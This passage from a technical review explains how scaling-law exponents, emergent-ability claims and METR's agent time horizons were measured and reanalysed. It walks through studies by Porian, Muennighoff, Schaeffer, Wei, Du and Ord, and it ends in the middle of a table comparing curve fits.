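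They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Both exponents come from the same runs, so the difference must come from the counting alone. But the models were tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time. The simulation also relies on a long extrapolation, because its smallest model has about 440,000 parameters including embeddings, roughly a hundredth the size of the smallest model DeepMind trained.

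### Correcting one thing at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's experiment as closely as they could and then changed its settings in stages. They analysed over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with 16 model sizes between 5 million and 901 million parameters.

| Stage | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
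|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out when calculating compute, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

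The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. OpenAI used a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens for models of every size. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only 100 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warm-up did. Small models therefore had to train on far more text than they needed to get past the warm-up. This made the best model size at low budgets come out too small, so the best size appeared to grow too steeply as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

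The fourth stage tested DeepMind's explanation. OpenAI's learning rate was set to reach zero after 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used at most 10 billion, so the rate had hardly fallen when they ended. Matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the loss but reduced the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. In the final stage, the team kept the learning rate constant during training and tuned that rate, the batch size (the amount of text processed per step) and one other optimizer setting for each model size. This gave almost exactly DeepMind's exponent, so careful decay can't be necessary to obtain it.

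These experiments needed new training runs but far less compute than training a frontier model. A full set of runs with a constant learning rate took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/3,800 of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues released their data, code and trained models.

### Why both explanations fit

The two groups agree that the largest cause was OpenAI's omission of the last layer from its counts. OpenAI's models used the same table of numbers for the embeddings and the last layer, so leaving out the embeddings meant leaving out the last layer too. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the last layer takes a lot. The groups disagree about whether this omission is enough to explain OpenAI's result.

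The explanation for the gap between Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and DeepMind's depends partly on which of Kaplan's results is being explained. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.88 from their raw data and 0.73 after adjusting for a batch size that was too large for small models. Pearce and Song tried to reproduce 0.73 and came close with the counting error alone. Porian and colleagues approximately reproduced both numbers. They got 0.84 to 0.86 with OpenAI's settings, and 0.717 when they kept their tuned optimizer but restored the long warm-up and left out the last layer again. By their account, getting from the adjusted exponent to DeepMind's takes two corrections.

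The published numbers aren't enough to determine why OpenAI's scaling law differs from Chinchilla's, because different combinations of faults can produce the same exponent. A simulation based on the Chinchilla formula can show that the counting error is big enough to explain most of the gap, but it can't rule out other faults in OpenAI's experiment, because the formula has no term for warm-up or batch size. Measuring the effect of the warm-up required training the same models with both long and short warm-ups.

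On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13, and shortening the warm-up lowered it by a further 0.10. Tuning the optimizer lowered it by about another 0.10, compared with the earlier runs that also had almost no decay. Porian and colleagues made these corrections in only one order, and the effect of each may depend on which others came first, so even the new runs don't establish a fixed share for each cause. Pearce and Song were probably right to call the counting error the primary cause, but its effect was not much larger than the others. They describe the two studies as complementary, which seems fair, since theirs found one of the three causes with algebra and two published papers.

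### The part of OpenAI's formula that may return

OpenAI's exponent has not held up, but its formula had a feature that DeepMind's lacks. In the Chinchilla formula, extra training text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. OpenAI's formula allowed the two to interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, put the interaction back with one more exponent, k:

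L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The Meta team tested it on 404 training runs from an earlier study, Farseer, and on 134 of their own. In both sets, they held back the largest models and predicted their losses from the rest. The average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% on the Farseer runs and from 0.83% to 0.39% on Meta's.

The results are less consistent for runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit. The error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on Meta's data, but that test had only three runs. On seven Farseer runs, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. Still, Videau and colleagues report that at frontier budgets, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by as much as a hundredfold. If that is right, how to train the largest models is still an open question, even though the dispute over OpenAI's exponent is settled.

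### A law for repeated text

OpenAI's and DeepMind's laws both assume that a model sees each token once. When text is scarce, developers train for several epochs, or complete passes through the same data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much the extra passes are worth. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective amount of data:

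D′ = U + U·R_D*·(1 − e^(−R/R_D*)).

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The fitted constant R_D* was 15.4, so four epochs are equivalent to about 3.7 epochs of fresh text. The total can't exceed the equivalent of 16.4 epochs of fresh text, however many times the text is repeated.

Muennighoff and colleagues used the same form of equation for model size as for repeated text. Parameters beyond the optimal number for U unique tokens add less and less, at a rate set by a second constant, R_N*, which they estimated at 5.3. Because extra parameters seemed to lose value faster than repeated text, they advised putting most additional compute into more epochs rather than a larger model.

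Both constants depended on the five coefficients of the underlying Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had not fitted these coefficients to their own runs, which used C4, a public collection of web text. Hoffmann and colleagues had run some experiments on C4 but published no coefficients for them, only the finding that model size and data should grow equally. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore took 54 C4 data points from the Chinchilla paper, set α equal to β, and fitted the formula themselves. They did not use the faulty coefficients that Epoch AI corrected, which came from different text.

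As a check, the researchers calculated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget and got 70 billion parameters, close to the 73 billion DeepMind had estimated for C4. Both estimates came from analyses of DeepMind's runs, so their agreement could not show whether the formula predicted the losses of the researchers' own models, which used a different tokenizer and different training code.

### Refitting the base reverses the advice

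Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues made that comparison in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), using the models and data that Muennighoff and colleagues had published from their training runs, including the 182 runs behind their fit. In 29 of those 182 runs the model saw its text only once, so the ordinary Chinchilla formula should have described them well. With the published coefficients, the formula explained 71.1% of the variance in their losses. Refitting the five coefficients to those 29 runs raised this to 98.9%. The figure was the same when α and β were kept equal, so the improvement didn't come from letting them differ.

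The refit also raised the constant for excess parameters, R_N*, from 5.3 to 3,294. A model 11 times the best size for its unique text has an effective size of only 5.5 times the best size under the old constant, but almost 11 times under the new one. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the original penalty on large models mostly compensated for errors in the base formula. Without that penalty, the best use of extra compute at 25 billion unique tokens is to train a larger model for fewer epochs, the opposite of the original advice.

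The diagnosis is convincing, but one discrepancy remains puzzling. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the Chinchilla formula, with no allowance for repeated data, explains 14% of the variance across the 182 runs, while Lovelace and colleagues report 44.5%. The two papers nearly agree once they add terms for repetition, at 78% and 77%.

The new advice is less certain to be right for large models. Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their own recommendation by training two models on the same 25 billion unique tokens with the same compute. The model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, while the one with 8.7 billion, trained for 7.1 epochs, reached 2.376. The reanalysis doesn't address this pair. The gap in loss is small, though, and each model had only one run. The smaller model also had a higher average score on 19 language tests, 25.9 against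 23.5, but nearly two thirds of that lead comes from a single test with 56 questions.

Lovelace and colleagues ran a similar test at three smaller budgets, using a new law with an explicit penalty for overfitting. In each case, their choice of a larger model and fewer epochs performed best. At the largest budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7. The best alternative, with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, reached 19.3. But the earlier pair of models used 465 times as much compute, so neither experiment shows which advice is better at the other's scale.

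Lovelace and colleagues do not report a response from the original researchers, but they credit them with making the correction possible by publishing the runs needed to refit the base.

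## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The scaling laws in the last two sections predict loss, but users care whether a model can do a particular task, and task scores don't always follow the loss. In 2022, a group of mostly Google researchers reported that some abilities were absent from small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule and that the models had improved steadily.

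### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models could not predict such an ability. As model size increases, the score stays near random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. Nine of the 16 authors worked at Google Research and three at DeepMind. Most of the results they discussed came from earlier papers.

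One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of over 200 tests. It mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters scored close to zero. The 13-billion-parameter model scored well above that, although OpenAI used less than twice as much compute to train it as the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion parameters.

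Experts had been misled by flat scores before. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same general design, but its 540-billion-parameter version used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored above chance.

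The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also anticipated the main objection, that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". To check, the paper measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. In all six, the loss was already improving in the smaller LaMDA models, whose scores were still near chance. The paper still called these abilities emergent because the loss didn't predict when the scores would start to rise.

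### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a simple mathematical model. Suppose a language model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other tokens. It then gets all L tokens right with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer:

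| Probability p for each token | Loss per token (−ln p) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

As p rises, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score barely changes at first and then rises quickly. Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match score at p = 0.5 and about 4 points at p = 0.95.

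A small test can make the flat part look even flatter, because a model with low accuracy can score zero, just like a model with no ability at all. With p = 0.2, a model has a 97% chance of getting every answer wrong on a test of 100 questions. The tester would need about 9,400 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. A model gets full credit for a question when it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, however close it came. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form:

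A = P(Z > τ).

Suppose each answer has a continuous score, but the test reports only the percentage of answers that reach a pass mark of 3. If the scores are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1, then as the average score rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the reported success rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

The p^L formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is false. A model could get every token right on half the problems and every token wrong on the rest. Its p would be 0.5, but its exact-match score would be 50%, not the 3% the formula gives. Checking whether the formula is a good approximation for a real model requires that model's answers.

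### Three tests

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo began with GPT-3 because anyone could query it through OpenAI's paid interface. They collected new answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they scored the answers by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size.

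They also generated more test problems and found that every model scored above chance, even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This supports the independence assumption, at least as an approximation for arithmetic.

The weakness of the GPT-3 test is that it covered only four model sizes, the only ones OpenAI's interface offered at the time: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The interface did not offer the 13-billion model, where Wei and colleagues had located the jump in the mixed arithmetic test. With only four sizes, and a 26-fold gap between the largest two, the test can't rule out a sharp bend in performance between them.

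For other model families, the Stanford team couldn't collect new answers. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private, and their developers had not released their outputs. The team therefore turned to published BIG-Bench results and looked at which metrics the jumps appeared under. To find candidates, they used a score from the BIG-Bench paper:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes).

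The emergence score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. Five models with results of 1%, 2%, 3%, 2% and 40% get an emergence score of 39, while five whose results climb from 1% to 40% in equal steps get 4.

At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. The team then checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Emergence appeared under four metrics on that list, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

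The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nine tasks in ten did, about nine emergent abilities in ten would fall under them even if the metric had no effect. The team could test the metric's effect more directly on LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had released the model's outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

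They also warned that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some would look emergent by chance. They multiplied 220 tasks by 40 metrics and 10 families and reported about a million combinations. The correct product is 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

The last test required training new models, though only tiny ones. As far as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo knew, nobody had reported abrupt new abilities in vision models, so they tried to produce some by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team counted only the images with an error below a strict cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images appeared to emerge suddenly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy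 also rose steadily, but it appeared to jump when the team gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right.

The vision tests show that a harsh metric can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. The evidence on whether this happened in GPT-3 or LaMDA comes only from the other two tests.

### Three claims that get confused

Suppose a pupil scores 58 on one exam and 61 on the next, and the pass mark is 60. The change from fail to pass looks sudden only because of the pass mark. A teacher who saw the marks might have predicted it, and it may matter a great deal to the pupil. Arguments about emergence often run together three similar claims:

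- The jump is an artifact of measurement, and the underlying skill improved steadily.
- Someone with access to the smaller models could have predicted the ability.
- The jump matters in practice.

Smooth improvement, predictability and importance are separate properties of an ability. Showing that a skill improved smoothly doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when the model would become useful, and an ability that nobody predicted may still turn out to be unimportant.

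### Is the jump an artifact?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo became more cautious about the role of metric choice as they revised their paper. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the NeurIPS version later that year, they said only that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that large language models may still have real emergent abilities.

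In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply on his personal blog, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denied that all of them do. He pointed to three BIG-Bench tasks that his team had rescored with partial-credit metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. The sharp rise still occurred at the same model size.

Metrics that give partial credit can still fall sharply. BLEU combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match a reference answer. If each word is right with probability p, these shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴. Their geometric mean is p^2.5, so the score drops from 88% at p = 0.95 to 18% at p = 0.5. A short answer with no matching run of four words gets zero. In simulations, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that ROUGE falls sharply too. They did not run the same check on BLEURT, which uses a trained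 neural network to score similarity, so their results weaken the evidence from partial-credit metrics but don't entirely remove it.

Wei's better example was a task that asks for words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. LaMDA's loss on this task has a kink at about the model size where the score starts to rise sharply. Loss has no pass threshold and doesn't require a whole answer to be right, so the scoring metric can't explain the kink. However, this is one task in one model family, and each point on the curve is a single model.

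Wei also cited tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. He doubted that changing the metric would smooth these curves. His doubt is reasonable for exact match. If per-token accuracy p rises steadily, the chance of getting all L tokens right, p^L, rises too, so a dip has to come from the model's answers, not the metric. But multiple-choice accuracy can fall while the correct option's probability rises, if a wrong option's probability rises more.

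#### A threshold under continuous metrics

The most systematic challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and compared them by training loss rather than size. On eight of 12 tests, scores rose smoothly as the loss fell. The other four tests were two broad exams (MMLU and C-Eval) and two versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

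Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved before the models reached the threshold, but Du and colleagues argued that this was not progress at the task.

Their argument is easy to check on a question with four options. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. An overconfident model that picks an option at random, giving it 70% and each of the others 10%, scores 0.12 when that option is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1.32 when it's wrong. Its average score is 1.02. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by losing its overconfidence. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss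 reached the threshold.

Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. That alone could make the Brier score improve smoothly, whether or not the models were getting better at choosing the right option, so the rescoring of LaMDA is open to doubt. Comparing each Brier score with the score for uniform guessing would be more informative.

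Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually rather than jumping once the loss was below 2.2. They checked continuous measures only for the multiple-choice exams, so the threshold in the maths problems could still be an effect of exact-match scoring. But their results are good evidence that some scores stay flat because the models have not yet begun to learn the task.

#### The luck of the training run

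The charts in the original paper showed one model at each size. A laboratory that trains the same model twice, from different random starting values or with the data in a different order, may get two models with different abilities.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to study this. The researchers took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the upper layer to random values. They then trained each model further on different mixes of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 restarts per mix. Near the point of emergence, the scores formed two clusters, as if the model had learned the skill in some restarts but not in others.

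Gradual change can look abrupt when the scores of repeated training runs fall into two clusters. Suppose a model scores 80% if it learns the skill and 25% if it doesn't, and the chance of learning it is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. The average over many runs would be about 31%, 42%, 58% and 75%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might well see 25%, 25%, 80% and 80%, a sudden jump even though the average rises gradually. Changing the metric would not remove the difference between models that learned the skill and models that didn't.

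*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared suddenly during the training of the public Pythia models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. The jumps came at unpredictable times, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a given task. This link to a change inside the network makes the jumps harder to attribute to scoring. However, the models are very small, and the finding concerns jumps during training, while the original claim was about jumps between model sizes.

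The random start may matter less for large models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while those of the smaller ones never did. But two models can make similar predictions on average and still differ on a particular task, so this doesn't rule out luck in larger models' results.

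*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes during training, in continuous statistics of the model's vocabulary and word lengths. These statistics avoid the problem of pass marks, but a sudden change in vocabulary is not a new ability.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported emergent abilities but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

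Researchers can at least test a new claim of emergence more carefully than in 2022. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Outsiders can do the first two with released outputs if these include the model's probabilities as well as its answers, but they need access to the model for the rest.

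### Could anyone have predicted it?

If the simple model were exactly right, exact match would be easy to forecast. The loss per token is −ln p, so

p^L = e^(−L × loss).

A laboratory could extrapolate the loss on correct answers from its small models and convert it to an exact-match score. A forecast loss of 0.05 per token would give a score of about 78% for a five-token answer. For longer answers, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the score, so even a smooth loss curve can give a poor forecast. For a 100-token answer, a loss of 0.01 per token gives 37% and a loss of 0.02 gives 14%.

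In his reply, Wei said that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. He said that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with about a thousandth of the compute, while some abilities could not be predicted even from models with half the compute. GPT-3's arithmetic, which jumped between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, is one such ability, at least for anyone who looked only at the scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo fitted GPT-3's arithmetic results after the fact and did not forecast the results of a model they had yet to test.

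#### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Rylan Schaeffer returned to this problem with a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, ran five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They needed new runs because they wanted each model's probabilities on every question. They then followed the calculation from loss to accuracy one step at a time:

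1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, out of everything it might have written next.
2. Exponentiating turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The question counts as correct if that share is the largest.

At each step, they measured how closely a question's score tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Step 2 did not change the ranking of the models. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The patterns were similar on the other benchmarks.

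The wrong options make accuracy hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the only wrong option 3%, while a larger model gives them 8% and 10%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 57% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

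Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had suggested in 2023 that continuous metrics were probably better for forecasting. This result qualifies that advice, since the Brier score is continuous but still hard to predict.

These correlations are for single questions, and an average over thousands of questions may be steadier. But they explain how loss can change smoothly while scores on the same benchmark are erratic. The authors suggest that forecasters might be able to find scaling laws for the wrong options too.

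#### What the loss reveals

Du and colleagues' models are a good test case for forecasting because their scores on many tasks followed their loss very closely. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on both a trivia test and a commonsense test, and models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same score. Du and colleagues also read the losses and scores of Meta's LLaMA models off published charts, and most of those points followed a common curve. Points from the largest model's early training did not, which they thought might be due to smoothing in Meta's charts. The LLaMA charts covered only question answering and commonsense reasoning, so Du and colleagues couldn't use them to test the threshold at a loss of 2.2.

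Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. All 28 scored close to chance on the four threshold tasks, so their scores would have given a forecaster little basis for predicting later improvement. Only the main training runs, which used up to 3 trillion tokens, crossed the threshold. On the exams, the probability of the correct option was also flat before models crossed the threshold.

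Knowing the threshold would help with later models of the same kind. But the value of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' training text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A laboratory with different data would have to find its own threshold by training a model that crosses it.

#### A second look at 46 tasks

Other researchers had reported that task scores follow simple curves in the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this claim by reanalysing results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. The proposed curve was

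y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the task score, x is the model's prediction error on a sample of text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Lourie and colleagues sorted the 46 tasks in the data by the shape of their results. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or broke through suddenly.

Of the remaining 61% of tasks, only those with sudden breakthroughs resemble what Wei and colleagues described as emergent. Some tasks may also lack a trend because the models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues found an example in a second dataset, where scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend. The trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' data, which covered a wider range of losses.

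Gadre and colleagues had said that single tasks can be hard to predict and that averages over dozens of tasks give clearer trends. The reanalysis therefore mainly shows the risk of applying their method to one task at a time, as someone worried about a specific dangerous ability would need to do, rather than refuting their paper.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring prediction error can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama improved sooner than models trained on C4 when prediction error was measured on C4 text, but later when it was measured on computer code. The task scores were the same, and only the prediction error on the horizontal axis had changed. Most of the dispute over emergence had been about the vertical axis, but a forecast depends on both.

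Lourie and colleagues used two existing sets of models, which they acknowledge may share unknown biases. They also say that better methods could make forecasts of task scores reliable. For now, a laboratory that wants to forecast a task score should first check that the task scales predictably in its own models.

### Does the jump matter in practice?

Wei's most practical objection was that users often want an exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no help. Token edit distance can also be an odd measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 5021 and each digit is a token, 9021 has one wrong digit and 4999 has four, though 4999 is far closer in value. Edit distance showed that the models' answers changed gradually, but not that the small models were becoming useful calculators.

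In other tasks, a partly correct answer is still useful. A reader may be able to follow a translation with a few wrong words, and a programmer can repair a nearly correct program. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo noted that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies of whether people judge answers as all-or-nothing.

A jump under exact match can matter for safety even when the metric is its only cause. If a model's accuracy on each step, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of five-step tasks it completes rises from 3% to 77%, assuming every step has to be right. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would get little warning, but might get more by tracking single steps. The 2023 paper advised that anyone who prefers a strict metric may need a lot of test data.

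The low scores at the start of the curve can matter too. If a user can easily check answers and try again, a 3% success rate is enough to be useful, because 100 independent attempts at the same problem have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A model with that success rate could easily score zero on a test that allows one attempt at each of a few dozen questions.

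## METR's time horizons refitted from public run data

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests models from many companies, reports a model's ability as a length of time, because a test score of 70% doesn't show how much work the model could take over from a person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its chart became one of the most widely shared in AI.

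METR evaluates models made by other organizations, and it releases far more raw data than DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Outside researchers have refitted its results several times. They mostly confirm that time horizons have grown at least exponentially, but they disagree about how long a task a model can complete reliably and how the trend will continue.

### What METR publishes

METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to the analysis code and the raw results. The results file records whether a model passed each task, how long the task takes a person, and whether that time was measured or estimated.

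The suite METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 short software tasks called SWAA, 157 longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and five AI research tasks called RE-Bench. METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of them, including all five from RE-Bench.

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long, rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. Records of the individual human attempts also appear to be public, although one outsider who reanalysed the data thought they weren't.

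### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to its results, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability of success, t the task's length, h the 50% horizon and β the slope. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

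80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. A METR researcher has pointed out that improving on its hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

METR fits h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. It computes confidence intervals by bootstrapping families, then tasks, then attempts. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

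### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that a model has the same chance of failing during every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon is the model's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the model's probability of success, so a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 64% of two-hour tasks. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed, and the model couldn't recover from a mistake.

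Ord checked the rule against METR's published numbers. If it holds, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise. He also drew his curve over METR's charts for six models and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic, with one parameter instead of two. He didn't formally compare the two curves, but asked for someone to do so.

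Human results didn't fit Ord's rule of a constant failure rate. People completed about half the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so the rule predicts a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but METR's chart showed over 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton ran the kind of comparison Ord had asked for. He used the Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task:

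p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's rule. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. At k = 0.6, the rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate at one hour. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model he tested. In February, Ord wrote *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in which he accepted the correction. He noted that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he was convinced because every estimate of k was significantly below 1. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people, and had changed little as models improved.

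The choice of curve strongly affects results away from the 50% point. In the table, the model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the logistic curve is set to the same steepness as the Weibull at that point.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
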